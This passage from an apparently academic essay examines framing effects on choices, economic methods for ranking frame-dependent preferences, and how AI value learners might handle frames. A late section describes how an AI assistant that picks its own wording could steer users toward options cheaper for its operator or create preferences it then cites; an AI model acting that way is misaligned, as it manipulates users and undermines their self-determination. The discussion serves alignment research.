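An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded doesn't necessarily reflect a preference either. Someone who scored every reply 50 would pass tests of repetition and rewording without reading any of the replies.

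A better test would ask the same people each question several times in each wording. Suppose a rater calls a prompt harmful 90% of the time under one wording and 60% of the time under another. Her answers will differ 18% of the time if she sees the first wording twice and 48% of the time if she sees the second twice, an average of 33%. If she sees each wording once, they will differ 42% of the time. The change in wording shifts how often she calls the prompt harmful by 30 percentage points, but it raises the rate of changed answers by only 9 points, which is the square of the shift (0.3² = 0.09). A study that only counts changed answers can therefore miss a large effect of wording or mistake ordinary variation for one.

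Comparing average ratings shows the effect more clearly if most people shift in the same direction. If they shift in opposite directions, as they may have in the security pair, the averages hide the effect, and only repeated answers from the same people can reveal it.

When answers vary under a single wording, the likely causes are noise, mixed considerations or an absent preference. If a rater instead answers consistently under each of two wordings but differently between them, any of the three readings could be right about her. PRISM included identical repetitions and PluriHarms included rewordings, but counting the raters who fit this second pattern would require both from the same people.

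## Methods for drawing one ranking from frame-dependent choices

Welfare economists study which policies make people better off, and they usually start from what people choose. If someone chooses one option over another, they infer that she prefers it and that it is better by her own standards. This approach, called revealed preference, gives contradictory rankings for a student who would choose the sure programme when the options are described with "saved" and the gamble when they are described with "die". Some economists use only the choices that stay the same across frames. Others estimate what people would choose if the frame had no effect.

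### Choice from a set of options under a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice problem as a pair, in which *A* is the set of available options and *f* is the frame. A function *c* then gives the option a person chooses from each pair. For the student:

- *c*({sure programme, gamble}, "saved") = sure programme
- *c*({sure programme, gamble}, "die") = gamble

In standard theory, *c* depends only on *A*. Besides wording, *f* can stand for the default option, the order of a list, or how heavily a company advertises each product.

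Salant and Rubinstein count something as a frame only if it affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Suppose a matchmaker is choosing a husband for a woman from a set of men. The woman isn't a frame, even though she could formally take the place of *f*, because a good match for one woman may be a bad match for another. The notation doesn't determine what is irrelevant. Anyone who writes the wording of the disease problem as *f* has already assumed that the wording is no part of what the student values, which excludes the frame-indexed reading.

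Recording the frame can reveal a pattern that would not be visible from the choices alone. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person chooses the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. Given any two options, she might choose either, so she appears to have no ranking, but given three, she never chooses the middle one. Someone who knew her ranking and her mood could predict every choice.

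### Ranking options only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) independently developed a similar framework and added a rule for judging what is good for a person. Under this rule, one option ranks above another only if, in every frame that counts, she never chooses the second when the first is available.

If both wordings count, the student's two programmes are unranked, because she chooses a different one under each wording. This doesn't mean she is indifferent between them, because they could stay unranked even if one were slightly improved.

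The rule can rank some options even when choices between others depend on the frame. In the earlier example of flats scored for location and size, one advertisement led a person to take (5, 5) and another led her to take (4, 7.5), so the rule leaves those two flats unranked. But if she would take (5, 5) over (4, 6) after reading either advertisement, the rule ranks (5, 5) higher and so recovers exactly the preferences she has.

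The rule would give the same ranking if she had an exact weight of 2.4 for location and the first advertisement had misled her into taking (5, 5) over (4, 7.5). It therefore can't distinguish an absent preference from a distorted one. This is less of a problem on Bernheim's view, which defines welfare by people's choices and not by any objectives behind them. On that view, a gap in the ranking means only that her choices conflict.

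The ranking can never run in a circle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. Offered all three, the person could choose none of them, since each would rank below another available option. But she would choose something, so the circle is impossible. Another advantage is that if she chooses an option in a frame that counts, no other available option ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked.

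The drawback is that including another frame can remove rankings but never add any. Salant and Rubinstein describe a buyer who multiplies the appeal of each product by its number of advertisements. She will choose any product over any other if it is advertised enough, so including every level of advertising leaves no two products ranked.

In a related example, a shopper notices products in a fixed order and picks the best of those she has time to consider. Suppose she prefers A to B but notices B first. She takes B when she is in a hurry and A when she isn't, so the rule leaves A and B unranked. It gives the order in which she notices products as much weight as her preferences. To rank A above B, an economist would have to exclude the choices she makes in a hurry.

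### Which frames to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions, but an economist must first decide which features belong to the options and which are only conditions of the choice. To separate the two, they suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A planner who must give her a red or a green car can ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. The time of choice is only a condition, because if the planner chose for her, it would refer to when the planner chooses rather than when she does.

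By this test, the wording of the disease problem is a condition of the choice, because an official can pick a programme for the student without repeating the wording she read, and the same people will live or die. The test is less convincing for Agamemnon if Bermúdez is right that how and why a person acts matter, because someone else choosing for him would act for different reasons. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* also disputes the separation, arguing that frames matter for welfare even though people don't control them when they choose.

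Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose a man chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what he wants. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would treat that step as evidence of what they want.

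A student who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 has also misunderstood her options, so an economist could exclude her answer. But if a student understands the numbers in both versions, the test gives no reason to exclude either of her answers, so both count and the programmes remain unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel object that asking the student herself which answer should count would only produce one more choice, made in a frame of its own. That choice could conflict with a later one about which choices to count, and there is no natural place to stop. An economist who lets the student's choice about her answers override the answers themselves has already judged it a better guide. Benjamin and colleagues make such a judgement when they give priority to reconsidered choices, on the grounds that people make them with fuller understanding.

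Evidence about which choices are mistakes sometimes conflicts. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of deciding which choices to exclude, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied the habit of avoiding risks even when the stakes are small, and the common ratio effect, in which people choose a sure prize over a larger but uncertain one, then switch when the chances of winning each shrink by the same proportion.

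| Method of detecting bad choices | What it implied about the two habits |
|---|---|
| Checking whether people understood the decision | No evidence that they are errors |
| Asking how confident people were in their choices | Choices *without* the habits are suspect |
| Looking for the same habits in similar tasks with no risk, where there is a right answer | The habits are errors |

The first method seems the safest, but it missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the tasks without risk, so it may also miss errors in risky choices. The other two methods had more basic problems. With the second, people often reported low confidence because they didn't know how a gamble would turn out, found the options nearly equal, or thought their own standards left the answer unclear. With the third, people often thought the tasks without risk involved risk, and the habits were much weaker among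 those who understood the tasks.

These results give reason not to treat hesitation as a sign of error. A student who says she isn't confident because her values don't settle the matter may be reporting an absent preference. Excluding her answer as a mistake would assume that frame-dependent answers are errors.

### What one answer per person can reveal

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs to know how each person would choose in every frame that counts, but Tversky and Kahneman had one answer from each student. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to get further with such data by making four assumptions:

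1. Everyone prefers one of the two options, and this preference doesn't depend on the frame.
2. The frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose in either frame, as when researchers assign frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it.
4. Nobody switches against the usual direction. In the disease problem, nobody would gamble under "saved" and take the sure programme under "die".

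In that problem, 22% took the sure programme under "die" and, by the fourth assumption, would also have taken it under "saved". Likewise, the 28% who gambled under "saved" would also have gambled under "die". The two groups of students differed only by chance, so these percentages apply to both, and the remaining 50% would switch.

| Type of student | Share of students | Preference under the four assumptions |
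|---|---|---|
| Always takes the sure programme | 22% | Sure programme |
| Always gambles | 28% | Gamble |
| Switches with the wording | 50% | Unknown |

Among the half who choose consistently, 22 / (22 + 28), or 44%, prefer the sure programme. The average of the two groups' answers is 47%, because it counts each switcher as half a vote for each programme.

The share of all students who prefer the sure programme is between 22%, if every switcher prefers the gamble, and 72%, if every switcher prefers the sure programme. A majority prefers the sure programme only if more than 56% of switchers do, since 22% plus 56% of 50% is 50%. The original percentages therefore don't show which programme most students preferred, even if all of them had a preference.

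The estimate depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If 10% of students would switch in the unusual direction, then 12% would always take the sure programme, 18% would always gamble and 60% would switch in the usual direction. These shares would produce the same 72% and 22% as in the experiment, but only 40% of consistent choosers would prefer the sure programme. If the number of unusual switchers is unknown, the share of all students who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

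### Extending the estimate to people who switch

To apply the 44% to everyone, one must also assume that being swayed by the wording is unrelated to which programme a person prefers. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence and think it often fails. People who care more about a decision may be less swayed by the wording. If so, and if those who prefer the gamble care more, they will be overrepresented among consistent choosers, and more than 44% of the switchers will prefer the sure programme.

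Goldin and Reck studied this problem at an American company that changed its pension scheme. The share of new employees who took part was 49.1% when they had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice either way, and 77.7% of those preferred to take part.

The employees who followed the default were probably less keen on the scheme than those who chose consistently. Better-paid employees, for example, were less sensitive to the default and more likely to prefer taking part. Goldin and Reck first assumed that employees who followed the default had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, and estimated that 70.9% of those who followed the default preferred to take part. A different model, in which people with more at stake were more likely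 to ignore the default, gave an estimate of 56.1%. For all employees, the two estimates were 75.0% and 69.2%. Both support the conclusion that most employees wanted a pension, but in the disease problem far more people switch and consistent choosers are much more evenly split.

Researchers can also learn about switchers by weakening the frame's influence without changing what people prefer. Suppose, for illustration, that full descriptions of the programmes lowered the share choosing the sure one under "saved" from 72% to 64%, and raised it under "die" from 22% to 30%. The share who always take the sure programme would rise by 8 percentage points, and so would the share who always gamble. Half of those who stopped switching would therefore prefer the sure programme. The preferences of the 34% who still switched would remain unknown.

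All of this assumes that the switchers have a preference to estimate. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's work suggests that they may sometimes have none, and Goldin and Reck accept that the analysis should then end with the consistent choosers. On that view, 22% of the students prefer the sure programme, 28% prefer the gamble and 50% prefer neither. The range from 22% to 72% no longer describes uncertainty about how many students prefer the sure programme, because the switchers have no preference to discover. Anyone who stopped switching after reading a full description might have formed a preference at that point.

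Some of the consistent choosers may also lack preferences. Every student might have answered at random, with a 72% chance of taking the sure programme under "saved" and a 22% chance under "die". The experiment would then produce the same percentages, and the calculation would still give 44%, although no student had a fixed answer. Ruling this out would require asking the same students several times under each wording.

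### Whether there is a rational agent inside

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to what they call preference purification, in which economists treat departures from standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent's preferences don't depend on context, but the shell distorts them before the person acts. Infante and colleagues see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent.

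The disease problem supports this objection. If the student had a perfect memory, paid full attention to both versions and made no arithmetic mistakes, she would see that they described the same programmes. But these abilities would not determine how much she should care about guaranteeing some survivors compared with keeping the chance that nobody dies. An economist who says that she would then have a complete ranking needs evidence that it comes from her and not from his theory.

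The objection is much weaker when the mistake is about facts. We can explain why someone miscalculated and took the more expensive of two mortgages without assuming an inner agent. Among the methods above, the objection applies more to Goldin and Reck's, because their first assumption gives every student a preference that doesn't depend on context. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids that assumption, but it leaves the student's programmes unranked.

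The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can usefully attribute purified preferences to people without supposing that those preferences exist inside them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he sees purified preferences as an account of what matters most to the actual person, which she can accept or dispute. Hausman also accepts that it would be a problem if nothing in people's behaviour could provide evidence about these preferences. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answered that his response still implicitly relies on an inner rational agent.

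Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner agent who reasons perfectly. An economist could then ask which preferences would fit with the rest of the person's attitudes.

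This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it may not produce a single ranking. The student would be equally coherent whether she always took the sure programme or always gambled. If her other attitudes favoured one of these, an economist would have some basis for correcting her. If they didn't, an economist who purified her preferences would have to choose for her. Hausman's test has a similar limit, because she might accept either ranking as an account of what matters to her.

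### Valuing opportunity instead

In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. On this approach, it is better for a person to have more options, whichever she would choose and even if her choice depends on the frame.

Suppose the most someone would pay for a keyboard depends on a number she has just seen. Purification would require an economist to work out what the keyboard is really worth to her. Sugden requires only that she can buy the keyboard if she is willing to pay its price when she sees it. Her preferences don't have to be complete or stable. This also gives him an argument for competitive markets, since sellers can profit by offering people whatever they are willing to pay for.

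However, larger sets of options can cause their own difficulties. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The larger selection gives her more opportunity, yet she leaves without a jam she would have chosen over any other flavour. Sugden can reply that she was free to buy it, but that may not satisfy someone who cares about what people end up with.

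The criterion also gives little guidance when two policies offer the same options. If employees can join or leave the pension scheme equally easily under either default, both defaults give them the same opportunities. But 49.1% take part under one and 85.9% under the other, and the company has to choose a default.

Public decisions such as the disease problem are harder still, because a government must choose one programme for everyone. It could hold a vote, but an official would have to write the question, and the result might depend on whether the ballot said "saved" or "die".

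## What an AI that learns human values should do with frames

Suppose a value learner has one student's answers to both versions of the disease problem. She chose the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die", and the system must now pick a programme for her. Even with complete data on how she behaves, it can't infer what she wants without assuming something about how her wants lead to her behaviour.

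### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a short theorem that explains why. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, scores each action she could take in each situation by how much she wants it. The planner, *p*, which includes her reasoning, biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into her behaviour, *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*.

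The theorem is that for any behaviour *π* and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into *π*. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. So even a system that watched someone forever could attribute any wants to her, as long as it also attributed mistakes that would explain why those wants led to her behaviour.

At least four accounts fit the student's answers:

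| Account | What she values | How she gets from her values to her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by "die" | The sure programme, under either wording | Chooses well under "saved" and badly under "die" |
| Misled by "saved" | The gamble, under either wording | Chooses well under "die" and badly under "saved" |
| Frame-indexed | The sure programme when she thinks of people saved, the gamble when she thinks of deaths | Chooses well under both |
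| No ranking | Neither programme more than the other | Follows the wording |

All four accounts predict the same two answers with certainty, so the answers give the system no reason to prefer one account over another. If it started with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 30%, in the order of the table, it should keep them.

Asking her more questions doesn't get around the theorem, because her answers are also behaviour. If she sees both versions together and settles on one programme, her revision is evidence of an underlying preference only if we assume that people who have one are more likely to revise. That assumption is reasonable, but the system has to get it from a source other than her behaviour.

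When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, and find that some of the simplest accounts are useless, such as that a person wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. These closely resemble the "no ranking" and "frame-indexed" accounts, so a system that favoured simplicity might adopt one of them for everybody, including people who had plainly made a mistake.

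An AI can't use simplicity to choose between the first two accounts either. Reversing both the student's preference and the frame in which she chooses well turns "misled by 'die'" into "misled by 'saved'". Armstrong and Mindermann prove that reversing both parts of an account hardly changes its complexity. They only conjecture that any sensible account of human biases is much more complex than the useless ones, on the grounds that it would have to specify so much, such as why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

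The mistake could be serious. Suppose the programme she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. A system that picks the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off, and one that tosses a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, whichever she prefers. Without more information, no method can guarantee an expected loss below 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind, under which any course of action could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

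They conclude that designers must build in "normative assumptions", claims about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People use such assumptions whenever they judge that someone else has made a mistake.

### Where the missing assumption might come from

One source of evidence about what people value is the process that produces a choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits either motive, but someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell them apart, as long as they knew what each step represented. The student's reasoning might be less revealing.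 If she thinks about guaranteeing survivors under one wording and about avoiding certain deaths under the other, an observer would learn that she cares about both, but not which matters more to her.

Another source is a theory of why people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system would then expect errors mostly where thinking takes a lot of time or attention, and give more weight to choices people have thought about longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve. The assumption works well for someone who picks the more expensive of two mortgages because the calculation is hard. It helps less with the disease problem, where the arithmetic is easy and people who think harder about one version are no less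 affected by its wording.

A third approach is to infer some of a person's values from others. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although we have never seen him near one, because we know he values his health. If a student consistently avoided gambling with other people's safety, a system might infer in the same way that she prefers the sure programme. But de Font-Reaulx defines a value as how a person would judge an outcome if she encountered it, and the student would judge the same outcome differently depending on its description. His definition gives each outcome a single number, so it assumes that the right way to judge an outcome is under one particular description, or under none.

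### Five policies and what each would do

Designers who can't avoid an assumption can at least compare the policies that different assumptions lead to.

| Policy | What it assumes | What it does with the student's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for bias | She has a ranking, and designers know how wording distorts it | Picks the programme that the model of bias favours |
| Average over frames | Distortions cancel out | Finds a tie, or follows whichever wording has more weight |
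| Index values by frame | Each wording brings out a real preference | Keeps both preferences, and needs a description before it can act |
| Act only on agreement | A choice is safe to rely on only if it survives rewording | Leaves the programmes unranked, then asks or holds back |
| Follow meta-preferences | Her views about wording have more authority than her choices | Picks the answer she trusts, if she trusts one |

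### Correcting for bias

To correct the student's answers, the system needs a model of how the wording changed them. Prospect theory, which seems the obvious candidate, allows several corrections. In the square-root version used earlier, the student chooses the sure programme when she counts survivors as gains and the gamble when she counts deaths as losses. If designers treat only the change of starting point as the bias, they must decide which starting point is right, and that choice determines which programme the corrected answer favours. If they treat the square root as a bias too and remove it, the programmes tie, because they save the same number of people on average.

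Each of these corrections is consistent with her answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a system with a fixed list of known biases will be wrong wherever the list is incomplete. It could instead learn people's biases and preferences together, but then the theorem applies again.

Correction works best when there is separate evidence of a mistake, such as a miscalculation or a misread number. Without such evidence, if the student never had a ranking, an AI that corrects her answers will make one up and attribute it to her.

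### Averaging over frames

Many AI systems average over frames, although nobody chose this as a policy. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of a person choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is how much she values it and *β* is how reliably she picks what she values more. If the model leaves out the wording of the question, it treats a student who chose each programme once as indifferent between them. The system would then pick the sure programme as soon as it saved 201 people, although she might still have no preference.

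The result also depends on how often the system asks each question. Suppose she favours the sure programme by 3 points under "saved" and the gamble by 1 point under "die". If the system asks both versions equally often, the average favours the sure programme by 1 point. If it asks the "die" version three times as often as the "saved" version, the average is zero.

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a similar difficulty with someone pricing a small violin. Her answers vary with the time of day and with whether the description mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. A system could average her answers, give extra weight to the evening ones because there are fewer of them, or try to find out whether her morning or evening self represents her better. Averaging makes sense if these variations are noise, but it would hide a real liking for handmade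 things.

### Keeping a separate preference for each frame

A system that stores a person's values separately for each frame would keep that liking, because it records what she would pay for the violin under each description. But she learns something about the violin from the word "handmade", so her two prices may differ because her information differs, even if her values are the same. In the disease problem, the wording adds no such fact about the programmes.

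A system that stores both of the student's preferences still has to choose a programme, and nothing about the outbreak itself determines which description to use. Broome's rule would count the result as the same outcome under either wording. Storing both preferences is more plausible when the person will go on living with a description. For example, a patient may cope better with a side effect if she thinks of it as a necessary part of recovery, and the system can give her that description along with the option.

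### Acting only where frames agree

The fourth policy applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which ranks options only where choices agree. A system that follows it can still learn a good deal from the student. She would presumably choose a programme that saves 250 people for certain over one that saves 200, however the two were described. She would also choose either of the original programmes over doing nothing and letting all 600 people die. So if the system has no time to ask her, doing nothing is the only option her answers rule out. It may pick either programme, but it shouldn't report its pick as her preference.

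If there is time to ask, the fairest wording seems to be a full description that gives both survivors and deaths, though the experiments with such descriptions gave no sign that they reveal a true preference. If she does have a preference and one wording obscures it, the policy also wastes the answer she got right, because the system ignores it.

The main advantage of giving each option a range of scores, or a separate score for each value, is that an AI can then represent a person who has no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems need this ability because people often hold values with no common scale. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. With a single score for each option, the AI would have to rank the two or treat them as exactly equal.

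Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates her options by each of her values, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. The student might rate the sure programme higher for guaranteeing survivors and the gamble higher for offering a chance that nobody dies, and then fail to weigh these against each other. The researchers expect the weighing to depend on context, so someone must still decide whether the way a choice is worded should count as relevant context.

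They also doubt that preferences are the right target for a general assistant, and suggest aligning it with standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on. A standard for a public health adviser might require it to say both how many people would survive and how many would die under every programme. This would settle how the adviser must describe the programmes to the student, but not which one it should recommend.

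### Following her views about wording

Under the fifth policy, the system asks the student how much the wording should matter. If she says it shouldn't matter at all, the system should treat the two versions alike, but it could do that by choosing either programme both times. A more specific meta-preference would settle the choice. For example, if she said she distrusts "saved" because it lets her forget the people who die, the system should pick the gamble.

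Meta-preferences, like the answers they are meant to correct, can depend on how the questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. The student may also never have thought about whether to trust the "saved" wording, in which case asking her could create the meta-preference. This policy still has an advantage over correcting for bias, because she can see the deciding assumption and object to it.

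### Building preferences out of brief questions

Armstrong developed a more detailed proposal in 2019 that combines several of these policies. It starts from small comparisons people make in their heads, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, all else being equal. A person makes few of these comparisons at any given moment, so the system also needs to know which ones she would make if prompted.

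The post *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these prompts, called one-step hypotheticals, as brief events, such as a friend's question or an email, that get someone to picture a situation and judge it. Each must be the first such event within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts haven't already changed the person's mind. The system estimates how the person would react to each prompt as if none of the others had happened, without carrying them all out. For the student, it would predict one reaction to hearing "saved" first and another to hearing "die" first.

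Keeping the prompts brief is a precaution. Armstrong warned that a question can steer a person's thinking and even create a preference, and that longer exchanges can create more extreme ones. In the violin example, he expected a real system to get one or two answers before its questions changed her attitude to the violin and tainted the rest. A reader objected that opinions usually improve with thought, so perhaps the early answers are the tainted ones. Who is right depends on whether she is discovering what the violin is worth to her or making it up.

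Another reader, Avturchin, asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose. The post's answer was that they would do a bit of both. It predicts that changes in phrasing and timing will produce more contradictory answers than they do for ordinary questions, but that the pattern of contradictions will be informative.

The system next combines everything into one utility function by grouping similar comparisons, weighting each group by how strongly the person feels, and adding them up. Her meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights, so a weak wish to be consistent need not override a strong feeling about a particular case. If guaranteeing survivors ended up with slightly more weight than keeping the chance that nobody dies, the system would choose the sure programme for the student.

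Armstrong calls this synthesis because he doesn't think there is a complete ranking to discover. He wanted a utility function partly because he expected it to stay stable if an AI system modified itself, which inconsistent human preferences might not. But the procedure fills every gap, so it would rank the student's programmes even if her values didn't determine a ranking, and a small change in how it weighs her feelings could reverse the result. Armstrong accepted that designers would have to make some arbitrary choices, and hoped that any reasonable set of them would avoid disaster.

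### Whether anything is left to check against

In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one reader argued that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. In this reader's view, preferences belong to a way of modelling people, and the task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was partly why he spoke of constructing the function rather than learning it. The reader worried about how it would sound to start every explanation with the claim that humans have no actual preferences. Someone suggested saying instead that humans have no actual *consistent* preferences, and the AI would look for a good approximation to the contradictory ones they do have.

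The difference between the two formulations matters because a synthesis can reflect contradictory preferences well or badly, but it cannot reflect preferences people don't have. A synthesis that made the student choose a programme saving nobody would be wrong by any standard she holds, but she may have no preference between the sure programme and the gamble. De Font-Reaulx would disagree, since he takes values to be psychological facts that extend even to outcomes a person has never considered. His view is very plausible for scorpions, but less so for choices where a person's other values support both options.

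### Relying on long reflection

The best-known alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI following it would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The one-step approach is deliberately more modest, because the AI would estimate how people as they are now would respond to a new question.

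Extrapolation is a natural way to deal with frames. If the student would reach the same ranking after long reflection whether she began with "saved" or "die", the system could use that ranking and disregard her first answers. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on people's wishes converging as they reflect, and it is meant to give little guidance where those wishes still differ.

Nobody can yet observe that much reflection. In the retirement study, students' revised choices agreed across sessions only slightly more often than their original ones did, but a few minutes of thought is weak evidence about the effects of years of it. Armstrong worried that people who think for very long might drift to values that depend on accidents along the way. If so, whether a question used "saved" or "die" could be the first of those accidents. A system would have to start the extrapolation from many wordings and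 compare the results. If they differed, it would again have to choose among the five policies.

### When the system also chooses the words

In the cases discussed so far, a researcher chose the wording. An AI assistant usually writes its own questions and explanations. This is a serious problem if the assistant treats frames as part of what people value.

Suppose the assistant's score depends on how well it satisfies the student's preference at the time. It can say "saved" and give her the sure programme, or say "die" and give her the gamble, and she gets what she wants either way. If one programme is cheaper for the company that runs the assistant, the assistant can pick the wording that makes her want that programme. Even without a motive to save money, it has a reason to talk about deaths if the gamble satisfies her more under "die" than the sure programme does under "saved".

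Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system may have an incentive to abandon a balanced description even if it assigns a low probability to frames being part of what a person values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a balanced description leads to a result worth 5 to her, while talking about deaths leads to one worth 9 if frames are part of what she values and 4.8 if they aren't. If the system assigns a 10% probability to frames being part of what she values, the expected value of talking about deaths is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.22, so it abandons the balanced description.

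Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as overriding someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that function badly. This distinguishes an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, provided the system already knows what she wants. The definition fails when her values don't rank the options. She loses nothing by her own standards whichever option the wording leads her to choose, so no wording counts as manipulation. She might still object to an assistant that chose its wording to make the choice for her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't capture self-determination.

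People without settled preferences may also be the easiest to change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that choosing something can make people value it more, most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A student nudged towards the gamble might come to prefer it, and the system could then cite a preference it had created. Kanwal and Tran argue that eliciting a preference also intervenes in how it forms, and they want alignment research to study which kinds of influence on people's values are acceptable. They suggest limits, such as requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection, but clever wording could influence that endorsement too.

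The risk grows as systems learn more about individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised learning but warns that a model trained this way would learn which framings are most likely to overcome a particular user's resistance.

The other policies are vulnerable too. A system that averages answers across wordings can ask one version more often, and one that relies on agreement can add wordings until no ranking holds across all of them, which leaves it free to choose. A partial remedy is to fix the set of wordings before the system knows what follows from each, or to draw them at random. This stops the system from steering the answers but doesn't make them more accurate.

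### Language models respond to frames too

An AI system that reads people's answers may itself react to how they are worded. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 language models to vote for A or B, 20 times in each of two wordings. Anyone who chose A would survive, and anyone who chose B would die if fewer than half chose B. One wording stated this directly, and models chose B in 4.3% of responses. The other said that those who chose B would die if more than half chose A, and that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. With that wording, models chose B in 68.8% of responses. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

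Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, but the second doesn't explicitly state that A-choosers survive when A wins, or specify what happens in an exact tie. It also mentions everyone surviving, which a reader could take as a hint to cooperate. The change in behaviour is too large to dismiss, but some of it may be a response to these differences in information.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared reframed moral, medical and legal dilemmas with plain paraphrases that had no intended slant, a comparison that many studies of human framing lack. In the main results, three small open models changed their decisions in 28.6% of reframed cases on average. Descriptions that appealed to different values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. More vivid descriptions changed 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrases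 did.

Some of the rewritings seem to add facts, though they were meant only to preserve them. In one example, "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The appeals to values always favoured the option the model had originally rejected, so the figures show how well a chosen frame can move a model, not how often wording would change its answer by chance. Several existing remedies made the models more sensitive to framing. Hwang and colleagues reduced the effect by adjusting the models' internal processing towards a fixed set of values, which makes decisions steadier but doesn't show that they are right.

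A frame can also have an effect that doesn't show in the choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a decision model called Jev that chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials of a modified framing task, under both wordings. The probabilities it reported for the options still shifted strongly with the wording, which a test of its choices alone would have missed.

Reward models trained on human ratings can also be frame-sensitive. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that such models gave to words offered as "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and found that the two sets of scores were not simply opposites. The paper suggests that reward models may be less able to tell bad responses apart because raters usually say which of two responses is better rather than which is worse. If so, the question developers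 ask raters could shape the trained system even if every rater had a stable preference.

### Instructions as evidence of what people want

Most AI assistants learn what a user wants from instructions, and developers' published guidelines give those instructions a lot of authority. OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which accompanies its public description of how its models should behave. It wants models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users according to a chain of command, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own judgement, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

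One attraction of this approach is that the user, rather than the assistant, chooses the words. If the student writes "make sure that some people survive", she has told the assistant something about her priorities. But she wrote the instruction with one description in mind, and if she had been thinking about deaths, she might have asked the assistant to keep open the chance that nobody dies. An assistant that notices the conflict could mention the other description before acting, though this might change what she wants.

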